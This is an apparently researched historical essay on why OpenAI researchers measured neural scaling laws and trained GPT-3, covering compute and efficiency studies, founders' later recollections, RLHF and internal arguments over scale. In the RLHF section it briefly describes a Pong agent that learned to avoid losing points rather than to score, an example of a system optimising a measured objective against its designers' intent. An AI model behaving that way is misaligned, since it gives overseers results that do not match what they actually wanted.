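The stated purpose was to prepare for rapid gains in AI. OpenAI argued that even a reasonable possibility of such gains made it "critical to start addressing both safety and malicious use of AI today". It also argued that responsible policymaking needed foresight and that society had to get ahead of these trends instead of reacting late. This is the plainest safety reason anyone gave for this line of research before 2020, and Amodei, who wrote the post with Hernandez, would go on to supervise the scaling-laws project. The post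 also contains an early version of that project's main idea, that in many current domains more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance". Amodei and Hernandez had measured only the compute, so the obvious next step was to measure the performance.

In a guest post for the research group AI Impacts, revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel reported that Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had also used the graph's trend to argue that "near-term AGI" was plausible. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Garfinkel thought the data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Hernandez partly agreed when he spoke to Koehler and colleagues in 2020. He said that if growing compute had driven progress and that growth stopped, progress should slow down. He treated the trend as only a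 modest reason to expect faster progress.

He thought the lesson was much clearer for other audiences. He believed governments should give academics large amounts of compute, for the same reason that nobody would want private companies to own all the particle accelerators. OpenAI had published the graph, which he helped make, as a reason to prepare for powerful AI, but he thought the head of a chip company such as Nvidia could also show it to investors as proof of demand.

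#### How AI training scales, December 2018

The second study, the source of the scaling paper's critical batch size, began with a puzzle. Researchers could use batches of tens of thousands of examples to classify photographs and batches of millions to play the video game Dota 2, and nobody quite knew why. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, traced the difference to noise in the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters would reduce the loss fastest. Every batch gives only an estimate of that direction. They measured how noisy the estimates are with a quantity called the gradient noise scale:

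B_noise = E[|G − G_true|²] / |G_true|²

G is the gradient calculated from one example, G_true is the true gradient, and E is an average over the examples. When the gradient is estimated from a batch of B examples, its squared error divided by the squared size of the true gradient is B_noise/B. If the noise scale B_noise is 1,000, this ratio is 10 for a batch of 100, so the estimate is mostly noise, and 0.1 for a batch of 10,000. Beyond that, extra examples add little.

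To test this, the three researchers trained networks on images, language, Atari games and Dota 2 at a wide range of batch sizes, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The noise scale roughly predicted the largest useful batch. It also tended to grow at least tenfold during training, as networks moved from obvious features to subtler ones. Larger batches worked for harder tasks, and the best batch size for Dota 2 was more than 10,000 times that for the simplest games.

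In their abstract, McCandlish and colleagues presented this work as a contribution to understanding. Their accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), gives more reasons. One is scientific, that training need not be "a mysterious art". There is also a practical reason, since finding the right batch size by trial is expensive and an estimate of the upper limit gives a developer a head start. They also reasoned that if harder tasks and better models can use bigger batches, one possible limit on the growth of training compute disappears. They expected that growth to continue, and said this made research on keeping AI systems safe more urgent. They wanted policymakers to use such measures to predict what future systems would be like.

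Thirteen months before the scaling-laws paper, its two leaders and their supervisor published a safety argument for closely related research. They also wrote that faster training makes more powerful models possible and speeds up research, so they knew that the work could bring such models closer. In doing it, they added slightly to the danger they described.

In 2018 the researchers kept their paper's abstract technical and put their reasons for concern in a post for general readers. If they did the same in 2020, that would explain why the scaling-laws paper makes no safety argument. This is only a guess, but the same three people led or supervised both projects.

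#### AI and efficiency, May 2020

The third study came out four months after the scaling laws. Compute had turned out to be easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are harder to measure. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much compute a network needed to classify photographs as well as AlexNet had. Between 2012 and 2019 the amount fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Moore's law would predict that the cost of computing fell by a factor of only 11 over the same period. Hernandez and Brown pointed out that the two gains multiply, so a good model of AI progress needs both.

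In his interview, Hernandez combined the growth in compute with an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 25-fold by 2018. The largest experiments of 2018 used 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012, so with the efficiency gain they had in effect 7.5 million times as much. He considered this a low estimate because it left out the progress that AlexNet itself represented. He thought researchers could use the scaling laws to separate the two factors, by scaling up an old design to see how much compute it would need to match a new one and crediting the difference to better ideas. The 2020 paper would then help measure progress in algorithms as well as guide training.

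Hernandez and Brown described their purpose in the accompanying post, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*. They said measurement could give industry leaders, policymakers, economists and potential researchers a basis for deciding how much attention AI deserved. Policymakers, for example, could get a better idea of how quickly the cost of using an AI capability falls. Measurement could also help developers, since unusually efficient models were promising candidates for scaling up. Hernandez and Brown invited readers to apply to the Foresight or Policy team and did not mention safety.

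Although the researchers were recruiting for a team called Foresight, they declined to predict how long the trend would last. They explained that credible forecasts take substantial work and that they would rather make none than make a hasty one. They said only that the results were a modest reason to expect powerful AI. The team's forecasting often consisted of measuring past trends carefully enough for others to extrapolate them.

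### Motives on record

Documents from 2018 to 2020 support four motives for the research: forecasting AI progress, informing other people's decisions, scientific curiosity, and training models more efficiently. The evidence for curiosity and efficiency is the most direct, because both appear in the scaling-laws paper. The paper also discusses forecasting, but only of a model's loss, not of AI's effects on the world. The evidence that the team wanted to predict those effects and inform policymakers comes from the neighbouring studies and from Hernandez.

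In these sources, safety is mainly a reason why forecasts matter. Amodei and his colleagues argued in 2018 that if AI was going to improve quickly, people should start working on safety early, and that a forecast would show how early. This is evidence that safety was a motive for the research programme. For the scaling-laws paper itself, the motive is an inference from what its leaders wrote in December 2018 and from their team's standing in May 2020. The inference is reasonable because the studies closely resemble one another and many people worked on more than one of them.

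It is unclear from the record which motive came first, or whether the researchers would have done the work for that motive alone. Hernandez thought that better prediction made AI developers both safer and more capable. A researcher who believed that did not have to choose between safety and capability, and so had little reason to write down which mattered more.

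## What have the researchers said since about their motives?

Since leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders have explained the scaling-law research to podcasters, senators, investors and would-be entrepreneurs. They give safety as a reason for measuring how models scale in only one of these accounts. In most of the others, they describe the research as a way to test a belief some of the team already held or to answer a question that interested a physicist. All of the accounts are recollections, the earliest from 2022, by people who now run a company that builds powerful AI and warns about its dangers.

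### Credibility for safety

The clearest statement of a safety motive comes from a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company released in December 2024. One founder says that the scaling work belonged to OpenAI's safety team because "forecasting AI trends was important to be able to have us taken seriously", and adds that they wanted safety taken seriously too. Someone replies, "Correct." Amodei had just said that they scaled up the models so that they could use RLHF on them, which explains why they built large models but not why they measured how the models improve.

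Some readers credit the remark to Olah and the reply, "Correct", to Amodei. A transcript of the Anthropic video with machine-made speaker labels only partly supports this. It attributes the remark to a speaker who elsewhere answers to "Chris", but under the same label is a line about joining OpenAI in 2016 as one of its first 20 or so employees. Olah was at Google then, so the software seems to have merged two people, and the other is probably Brown. Which of them made the remark matters a little, because Brown co-wrote the scaling paper and Olah only commented on it. The transcript attributes the reply to Clark, but the captions, which have no names, mark a change of speaker between the reply and Clark's next line. So the reply may well be Amodei's. Whoever spoke, Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei were all in the room, and none of them objected.

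The wording is also in doubt. The captions have "taken seriously", but the labelled transcript and Coconote's *Exploring AI Development and Safety*, another machine transcript, have "take them seriously". The second wording would mean that the team wanted to make itself heed the trends, which has more to do with planning than with reputation. The captions are probably more accurate, because both transcripts contain similar errors elsewhere. Coconote has "recruit sand" for "recruit Sam", and the labelled transcript has "hurting behavior" for "herding behavior".

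In the same conversation, the founder who found AI researchers wary of ambitious ideas, probably Kaplan, adds that nobody can care about safety without believing that AI could become very powerful. Another founder compares those researchers to the nuclear physicists of 1939. Enrico Fermi resisted the idea of a nuclear bomb because it sounded crazy, while Leo Szilard and Edward Teller took it seriously because they feared it. In this founder's view, caution can mean either worrying about harm or refusing to believe that a big idea might work. If most AI researchers were cautious in the second way, a safety team's arguments about danger would not have persuaded them, but a forecast based on a measured trend had a better chance.

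Kaplan later used the scaling laws in this way. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) told a US Senate forum on AI risk that larger systems had consistently turned out to be smarter, and that members of Anthropic's founding team had made this precise in 2019. "With this in mind," he gave two reasons for concern: developers may struggle to control systems that are becoming as intelligent as they are, and rapid progress could disrupt jobs and the balance of power between countries. This argument from the trend to the danger fits the founders' account, but Kaplan made it four years after the measurements, and the team had left it out of the 2020 paper.

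In the earliest account, the Future of Life Institute's 2022 interview, Daniela Amodei names the scaling laws and GPT-3 among the work her team was known for. She then says that the team had "also done a lot of different safety research" and gives *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example. She thus lists the scaling laws separately from safety research, but she was introducing her colleagues rather than classifying their papers, so the distinction is weak evidence of the team's motives.

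Her brother distinguished less sharply between scaling and safety. Matuschak's page of notes *Anthropic AI*, which appears to quote the same interview, has him describing the group's work at OpenAI as a bet on "basically scaling plus safety". He then rephrases this as a bet on safety that treated scaling as a big part of the path to AGI. Because he puts scaling first and then safety first within one sentence, neither version is good evidence of which mattered more to him in 2019.

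### Forecasting for planning

A forecast can also help the people who make it decide what to do. At the Council on Foreign Relations' CEO Speaker Series in early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that his group had measured the trends when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train, about what an academic grant would cover. They forecast that the trends would continue for models costing $100 million, $1 billion or even $10 billion. If so, AI would have huge effects on the economy, and the group realised for the first time that it would probably have huge effects on national security too.

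The "second realization", as he called it, was that a technology this important had to be built well, which meant making unpredictable systems reliable and thinking about how people and governments would use them. In this version, the concern for safety follows from the scaling results. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the same order, explaining why the founders expect rapid progress and how that "led us to be concerned about AI safety". It says that many of them have thought very rapid progress quite likely since they discovered the scaling laws, although in 2019 they could still imagine obstacles such as logical reasoning or long-term memory.

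Amodei, at least, must have been worried about AI safety before the scaling results, because he had been publishing on it since 2016. The results may have made him more worried.

These accounts understate how long the founders had cared about safety, which is odd because a longer history would help Anthropic's case. The accounts were most likely meant for newcomers, who need convincing that AI will be powerful before they will listen to warnings about it. Amodei was also answering a question about why he had left OpenAI. He said its leaders broadly accepted the scaling hypothesis, the claim that more compute and data would keep producing more capable systems, but did not take its consequences seriously enough. He therefore had reason to present scaling as something they agreed on and safety as the reason he left.

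These accounts are also hard to use as evidence of motive because they describe what the group concluded from the trends, but not why it measured them. The researchers could have made the measurements for some other reason and then found them useful for planning.

### A bet on scale

Amodei already believed in scale before the team fitted its equations. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed the view gradually between 2014 and 2017, starting at the Chinese internet company Baidu. The task of his group there, in the United States, was to build the best speech-recognition system it could. He had plenty of data and processors, so he tried adding layers to the network, training it for longer and giving it new data, and saw very consistent patterns.

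Amodei at first assumed that this pattern was specific to speech. Then, shortly before OpenAI started, he met Sutskever, who told him that "the models, they just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that the pattern was general, and he later saw it in robotics and the video game Dota 2. Radford's work on GPT-1, the predecessor of GPT-2, convinced him about language. With a little extra training, the model could do tasks other than predicting text, which made it seem to him "halfway to everywhere".

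He put the idea into a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In an early 2026 interview with Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he summarised it as the claim that clever new techniques matter very little and only a few things matter a lot. He thought he had listed seven:

- the amount of raw compute;
- the quantity of data;
- the quality and breadth of the data;
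- how long the model trains;
- an objective that can keep driving improvement at any scale, such as predicting the next token or reaching a goal;
- two conditions to do with numerical stability, so that training runs smoothly.

His 2023 list was somewhat different, and he could not remember its seventh item. It included the number of parameters, which is not on the later list, and "symmetries". By this he meant that a network's design should suit the regularities in its data. For example, an image classifier should recognise a cat wherever it appears in the picture.

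The date is uncertain too. In 2026 he told Patel that the hypothesis dated from 2017, but also that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the document. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. In a 2023 conversation with Patel, he had placed it around the time of the first Transformer paper, published in June 2017. Both dates are earlier than the first study he published with Kaplan and McCandlish, in December 2018. He had still not made the document public in 2023, though he thought he probably should "for historical reasons".

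The document covered more than language, and Amodei describes the scaling laws for language models as "one example" of what it predicted. The hypothesis listed factors that should matter, and the 2020 paper measured the effect of three of them: parameters, data and compute. In the Anthropic transcript, a speaker who is probably McCandlish, one of the paper's two leaders, remembers Amodei telling him about the big blob of compute, parameter counts and the number of neurons in the brain just before they started working together. He came away thinking that "this stuff is much more serious than I realized".

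*Core views on AI safety* fits this history. According to Anthropic, some of the founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter, and guessed that the total compute used in training might be the most important ingredient. A graph then showed that the compute in the largest models was growing tenfold a year. This must be the graph in the 2018 post by Amodei and Hernandez, since a doubling time of 3.4 months means eleven- to twelvefold growth a year. In 2019 the team "made this idea precise" with scaling laws. Kaplan's Senate statement cannot corroborate the company's account because it repeats the passage almost word for word, changing only "some of us noticed" to "we discovered".

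Amodei has given different accounts of how confident he was before the measurements. In a 2023 interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said that GPT-2 had made him confident in 2019. Given five examples of English sentences with French translations, the model would try to translate a sixth. It translated terribly, perhaps worse than someone looking up each word in a dictionary, but nobody had trained it to translate. He thought the pattern would continue with scale because predicting the next word was such a rich task that "it just absolutely has to work". But in 2026 he told Patel that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, it was "a 50/50 thing".

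These statements conflict less than they seem to. Someone can be nearly certain that larger models will predict text better and still give even odds that this will lead to AI as capable as people. Success may also have led him, in 2023, to remember being more confident than he had been. If the odds were anywhere near even, the team had good reason to measure scaling before spending heavily on it, whether it cared about safety, commercial success or both.

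Hestness and his colleagues at Baidu reported power laws in 2017. When Patel asked about Baidu's scaling-laws group, Amodei called it an offshoot of the speech work he had been part of. So a commercial laboratory had measured much the same thing as OpenAI, apparently without any thought of AI safety. A belief in scale was enough to motivate that group and could have been enough to motivate OpenAI's.

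### A physicist's question

Kaplan (2025) gave a simpler reason in *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to startup founders in San Francisco. He said the scaling laws came about because he was "asking the dumbest possible question". In the 2010s people liked to say that big data was important, so he wanted to know how big it should be and how much it helped. People had also noticed that larger models did better, and he asked how much better. "We got really lucky," he said, because the answer was as precise as anything in physics or astronomy.

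He thinks physicists are trained to look for the biggest trends and then describe them as exactly as possible. When AI researchers told him that learning was "converging exponentially", he would ask whether they were sure it wasn't a power law. The two lead to very different forecasts. If a model's remaining error shrinks exponentially, each halving takes the same number of extra training steps, whereas under a power law each halving takes far more steps than the one before.

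When his friends kept telling him that AI was becoming a big deal, Kaplan was sceptical because people had already been working on it for 50 years. Amodei, by contrast, expected larger models to be better and wanted others to see it. But he shared some of Kaplan's surprise, telling Patel that he would not expect such precision in a messy empirical field.

Kaplan also gave his audience practical reasons for wanting an exact trend. A researcher who does not know the trend cannot tell whether a new method beats it. He said the "holy grail" is a steeper slope, because a developer who finds one gains a bigger advantage over its competitors with every increase in compute. He now uses scaling laws mostly to check whether something has gone wrong in training. Kaplan described these uses in 2025 as chief science officer of an AI company, so they are poor evidence of his motives in 2019, when he was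 a physics professor.

Kaplan's talk does not mention safety when it explains how the work began, but he may have had safety reasons as well. In the Anthropic conversation, released six months earlier, a founder, probably Kaplan, says that the group was excited about language models partly because of safety. People had feared that AI would become very powerful without understanding human values, or even being able to communicate with us. A system that learned from language would have to pick up much of the knowledge that people leave unspoken. This would be a reason to study language models in particular, though the 2020 paper does not mention it.

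### How reliable are the recollections?

In order of date, the accounts give safety as a reason for measuring scaling only once, almost five years after the paper.

| Date | Speaker | Source and audience | What the account says |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Dario and Daniela Amodei | Future of Life Institute, listeners interested in large-scale risks | The group was betting on scaling and safety together |
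| March 2023 | The company | Anthropic, readers of its website | The laws made precise an idea that some founders already held |
| 2023 | Dario Amodei | Patel, podcast listeners | He had come to believe in scale by 2017 |
| 2023 | Dario Amodei | a16z, startup founders | GPT-2 gave him confidence that scaling would work |
| December 2023 | Kaplan | Kaplan, US senators | Repeats the company's account |
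| December 2024 | Several founders | Anthropic, viewers of a company video | Forecasting would get the safety team taken seriously |
| Early 2025 | Dario Amodei | Council on Foreign Relations, members interested in foreign policy | The trends revealed how much was at stake |
| June 2025 | Kaplan | Kaplan, startup founders | He asked a simple question about size and data |
| Early 2026 | Dario Amodei | Patel, podcast listeners | The laws were one example of his earlier hypothesis |

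Each explanation suited its audience. Kaplan talked to startup founders about naive questions and competitive advantage, and Amodei talked to foreign-policy experts about national security. That isn't necessarily dishonest, since people with several reasons tend to mention the one that interests their listeners. Kaplan's silence about safety in his talk is therefore weak evidence about whether he cared about it, and the safety motive given in a company video needs support from other sources.

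Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. *Core views on AI safety* says that a major reason the company exists is the need to do safety research on the most advanced systems. If the scaling laws began as safety research, the founders were already taking that approach before they had a company to defend. It would be less flattering if they had started out curious about how models improve, learned how to build stronger ones and only then decided that the results were dangerous. This interest could affect the founders' memories even if they are being honest. By 2024 the scaling laws had helped persuade many people to take powerful AI seriously, and the founders could easily remember that welcome effect as something they had intended.

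Part of the 2024 account has independent support, because Hernandez linked the scaling paper to one of OpenAI's safety teams in May 2020, although the founder who speaks of "the safety team" makes several teams sound like one. The claim about being taken seriously has weaker support. Hernandez wanted the team's results to inform policymakers and others, which is close to wanting them to take AI seriously, but he did not say that the team was trying to get people to listen to safety concerns.

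The other motives, curiosity and a belief in scale, are easier to believe. Hernandez said in 2020 that the team's physicists simply wanted to understand things, so Kaplan's memory is not the only evidence for curiosity. Amodei's belief in scale already appears in the 2018 post on compute. Neither motive does much to strengthen Anthropic's claim that the research was about safety, so its founders had less reason to invent them.

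The sources are less varied than the table suggests. Amodei speaks in most of them, and he is unsure of the date and contents of his own memo, though he has no obvious reason to mislead anyone about them. McCandlish has said almost nothing about his motives. The team probably didn't all share a single motive. Kaplan could have asked his question out of curiosity, while Amodei supported the project because he believed in scale and worried about where it would lead. In that case, the wish for credibility would better explain why a safety team took on the work than why Kaplan wanted to know the answer.

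Testimony from people with less at stake in Anthropic would be the most useful check. Radford, Wu, Child, Gray and Chess, the co-authors who neither founded Anthropic nor joined its early research, don't seem to have explained why the team measured scaling. Sutskever doesn't seem to have explained it either, and the only source here for his remark about models wanting to learn is Amodei's retelling. No document on the question has come to light from *Musk v. OpenAI*, the lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. Amodei's memo would also help. He has described it to Patel twice, at some length, without saying whether it mentioned safety.

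## Why did the same group go on to train GPT-3?

Measuring how language models improve with size took far less compute than training GPT-3. On the team's usual schedule, a full run of the largest model in the scaling-laws study would have taken about 14 PF-days, while GPT-3 took about 3,650, roughly 270 times as much. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, lists 31 authors, including all ten from the scaling-laws paper. An interest in forecasting AI progress doesn't fully explain why they went on to train GPT-3, because they could have published their curves and left the next model to others.

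Three reasons have come out since 2020, all different from the one the GPT-3 team published that year. Amodei has said that RLHF needed more capable models. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he also argued inside OpenAI for scaling up fast to gain a lead over rivals. Anthropic has said that the scaling laws partly justified the effort.

### The published aim

In 2020, a developer who wanted a language model to do a particular job usually had to fine-tune it by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. The GPT-3 team wanted to avoid this because collecting examples for every new task is slow, and a large model trained on a narrow set of them can pick up accidental patterns. The team also pointed out that people often need only an instruction or a couple of examples to learn a task.

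The team hoped a model could learn a new task by reading a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters, which is called few-shot or in-context learning. GPT-2 was bad at this, scoring only 4% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. But a model has to store many skills in its parameters to learn this way, so the team guessed that the ability would grow with size and trained GPT-3 to test this.

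GPT-3 mostly uses GPT-2's design at a much larger scale. It has 96 layers with a width of 12,288, which by the usual formula gives about 174 billion parameters, and a context window of 2,048 tokens. The team trained it on 300 billion tokens, most of them from a filtered crawl of the web, with the rest from WebText2, two collections of books and Wikipedia. They gave more weight to the sources they trusted, so training covered WebText2 almost three times but less than half of the filtered crawl. They also trained seven smaller models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens.

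The guess about size was mostly right. Across 42 tests, average performance rose faster with model size when the prompt included examples than when it didn't. With examples, GPT-3 scored about 30% on Natural Questions, still well short of the best fine-tuned systems. But it did little better than chance on some tests that involve comparing two sentences.

This aim does not concern safety. The paper discusses misuse, bias and energy use as consequences of large models, not as reasons to build one. The claim that GPT-3 was a safety project has to rely on other evidence, the best of which concerns RLHF.

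### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. Usually a programmer has to write a formula for the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score and very hard for a task like scrambling an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with human judgments. Amodei and Brown were both among the authors. The method runs in a loop:

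1. The system acts, clumsily at first, and the computer records what it does.
2. A person watches two clips, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. The person can also call it a tie or decline to compare them.
3. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving the behaviour in each clip a score.
4. The system trains to earn a higher predicted score, and its new behaviour provides clips for the next comparisons.

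If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores that the reward model gives to two clips, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%, much as the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

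A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as the true reward. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. In Q*bert, the system never learned to finish the first level from human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

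Christiano and colleagues also found that people had to keep providing comparisons throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted. A system playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. This is a small example of a problem that worried Amodei in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", where a system does well on the objective it is measured by but badly on the one its designers intended.

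Christiano and colleagues stated a safety purpose in their paper. They wrote that the difficulty of specifying goals underlay recent concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours, citing "Superintelligence" and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They thought that being able to tell a system what we actually want would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns. The scaling-laws paper offers much less of a safety rationale. Some people in AI safety still doubt that RLHF was really safety research, because it also makes products more valuable. Anthropic argued in 2023 that it was, partly because later safety methods built on it.

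### Did RLHF need a bigger model?

For some time the work stayed with games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, November 2018), which Amodei also co-wrote, combined comparisons with recordings of people playing. The resulting system beat one that only imitated people on seven of nine games and outplayed humans on two. But games have little to do with human values, and Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025), her history of OpenAI, that Amodei wanted to move beyond such toy problems. GPT-1 suggested that language models might be the way to do it, but it was too limited itself.

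In 2019 Amodei told Hao that he wanted a language model people could talk to and correct through feedback, and that it had to be strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He said this while he was still at OpenAI, so it is better evidence than the founders' later recollections. However, Hao uses the remark to explain why Amodei's safety researchers joined Radford in building GPT-2, and Amodei doesn't mention GPT-3 in it.

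In Anthropic's 2024 recording, a founder, probably Amodei, makes the broader claim that RLHF was "the whole reason" for scaling the models up, because the existing ones "weren't smart enough" for it.

RLHF should work better on a stronger model. The method can only steer a model towards answers it can produce, and if all of them are nonsense, people's choices between them convey very little about human values. The reward model also needs enough language ability to predict what a reader will think of a text. In language experiments it usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it has the same weaknesses.

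But the dates fit the claim poorly. OpenAI researchers had already applied RLHF to language by September 2019, eight months before GPT-3. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. A version twice that size had existed since February. If the main obstacle had been that the models weren't smart enough, the obvious first move would have been to use the smartest one available. There may have been practical reasons not to, since RLHF requires running several networks at once.

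The research on learning from human feedback didn't move to GPT-3 as soon as the model was ready, either. The GPT-3 paper mentions learning goals from people only as one of several promising future directions. Four months later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the same loop to summaries of Reddit posts. People compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned to predict which they would prefer, and each language model learned to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. The language models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, so even the larger was about a twenty-sixth the size of GPT-3.

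RLHF research on language therefore began before GPT-3 and continued for a while without it, so "the whole reason" is an exaggeration, at least for the last and largest step.

A weaker version of the claim is better supported. Discussing human values is much harder than summarising a Reddit post, and a model of 774 million parameters could not have done it. Later results also suggest that large models and human feedback work well together. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) found that people preferred GPT-3's summaries to human-written ones only 19% of the time, compared with 35% for InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. A new method that learned from just 100 written comments reached 51%, about level with the human writers. Size alone did not produce the summaries people wanted, but a capable model could learn a lot from very little feedback.

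In 2023, Anthropic argued more generally that some safety methods work only on large models. It named two: debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges, and constitutional AI, in which a model checks answers against written principles. Anthropic added that the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, in which case studying them would require having such a system.

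The wish to do RLHF may explain why a safety team took an interest in language models and wanted better ones, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. A researcher can say of any model that it isn't smart enough yet, so the same reasoning would have supported a model of 20 billion parameters or a trillion. Explaining why GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 requires looking at the argument inside OpenAI.

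### A lead over rivals

OpenAI had warned that people could misuse GPT-2, for example to write fake news, and a larger model would make that danger worse. According to Hao, Amodei still argued that OpenAI should scale up its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. Altman agreed. The aim was to lengthen OpenAI's lead, which required making GPT-3 as big as possible.

The plan is to use the time between building a model and releasing it to find out what the model does and make it safer. If OpenAI is well ahead, it need not hurry, because nobody else has anything comparable. If it is only slightly ahead, a rival may release a similar model first, and then the caution achieves nothing. So the plan works only if OpenAI has a large lead and actually waits. It also assumes that somebody else would have built such a model fairly soon anyway.

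*Gods and Demons* (2025), the tenth chapter of Hao's book, describes Amodei's general view in similar terms, as speeding up AI development while slowing its adoption. Of the safety arguments, only this one is a reason to train the largest possible model, since RLHF needed a better model and forecasting hardly needed one at all.

Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100s, then the most powerful chips for training neural networks. Hao writes that Amodei wanted to use all of them at once, when people considered a few dozen a lot. Many colleagues doubted that it would work. Some preferred to scale up gradually, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable.

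Those colleagues also had a good point about safety. Researchers learn more about what larger models will do from several modest steps than from one huge one, because at each step they can test their last prediction before building the next model. But a lab gains a lead over its rivals by taking the huge step before they do. Amodei's safety team had reasons to want both the knowledge and the lead, and if Hao is right, Amodei chose the lead.

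Amodei did not win the argument on safety grounds alone. Hao reports that Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling up Transformers, Brockman wanted to keep raising OpenAI's profile, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible. Amodei also had reasons besides safety. GPT-2 had led him to think that scaling language models might be the fastest path to AGI, while OpenAI's robotics team kept having hardware problems. The rivalry with Brockman that Hagey describes may also have mattered, since the company's largest project would have been a considerable prize. Soon afterwards, OpenAI promoted Amodei to vice-president of research.

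Hao's account is detailed, and Deck's (2025) review in *The Nation*, *The True Threat of OpenAI*, calls her history of the company "meticulous". But a reviewer cannot check what people said in private meetings, and what they argued there may not reflect their motives, since someone trying to win over sceptical colleagues may choose the reasons most likely to persuade them. Amodei's leading role is easier to accept. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that some people see him as the pioneer of the GPT-3 project.

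The GPT-3 paper supports part of Hao's story about the hardware. The team trained all its models on V100s, using only "part of" a cluster that Microsoft provided. Nvidia rated the V100 at up to about 125 trillion operations a second for this kind of arithmetic. In its 2018 post on compute, OpenAI usually assumed that chips ran at a third of their rated speed. At that rate, 10,000 V100s would have finished training GPT-3 in about nine days, and in a month they could have supplied more than three times the compute. GPT-3 was enormous for its time, but it was probably not the largest model the cluster could have trained.

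OpenAI's next steps fit the plan even less well. In May 2020 it published the GPT-3 paper, which gave the model's size, mix of training data and training settings. In June it announced an API, a service through which outside developers could use the model. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers, so it could still control who used it and how, but the plan had been to delay a release. The group had also published its rule for allocating compute in January, which a company intent on a long lead would have done better to keep secret.

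Amodei may still have been sincere. He was one of several people with influence over the company, and some of the others wanted attention or revenue. According to Hao, scaling laws and RLHF both began as safety projects, and many safety-minded staff later felt that Altman had taken over their work for purposes they opposed. Amodei may have meant to hold the model back and then lost that argument. But he can't have been relying much on secrecy in January, when he put his name to the scaling-laws paper.

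### What the scaling laws recommended

In its 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic says that the effort to train GPT-3 was "justified in part" by the scaling laws. A justification is not quite the same as a motive, since a reliable forecast makes an expensive project less risky but does not explain why anybody wants the result. The forecast would have helped Amodei against colleagues who thought a hundredfold jump unscientific, because the team could now estimate the result in advance.

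The early results could have influenced the decision to build GPT-3, even though the paper did not appear until January 2020. Anthropic dates the scaling laws to 2019, and Hao writes that one of Amodei's teams was developing the idea around the time of GPT-2.

The scaling laws influenced GPT-3's design. The GPT-3 team wrote that, because of the scaling-laws analysis, they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model used about as much training compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters. They chose the shape of each network to suit the hardware, since the scaling-laws study had found that shape made little difference to performance. They also used the gradient noise scale from the 2018 study to help set the batch size.

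Even so, GPT-3 is smaller than the best size under Kaplan and colleagues' rule. At six operations per parameter per token, training 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or about 3,650 PF-days. Under the rule, the best model size is 1.3 billion parameters times C^0.73, where C is the compute in PF-days after correcting for batch size. The result depends on how one makes that correction, and without it C is 3,650. GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens, and the team's formula gives a critical batch size of about 13 million tokens for a model this good, which reduces C to about 2,900. Training at the critical batch size would use twice the minimum compute, which would make C about 1,800.

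| Correction for batch size | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 520 billion | about 100 billion |
| For GPT-3's actual batches | about 440 billion | about 120 billion |
| For batches of the critical size | about 310 billion | about 170 billion |
| GPT-3 as built | 175 billion | 300 billion |

The middle correction, which best matches what the team did, calls for a model two and a half times as large as GPT-3, trained on less than half as much text. The team may have had practical reasons to choose a smaller model. A bigger model is harder to split across many chips and, as Kaplan and colleagues had noted, costs more to run once trained. Using the same 300 billion tokens for all eight models also made them easier to compare.

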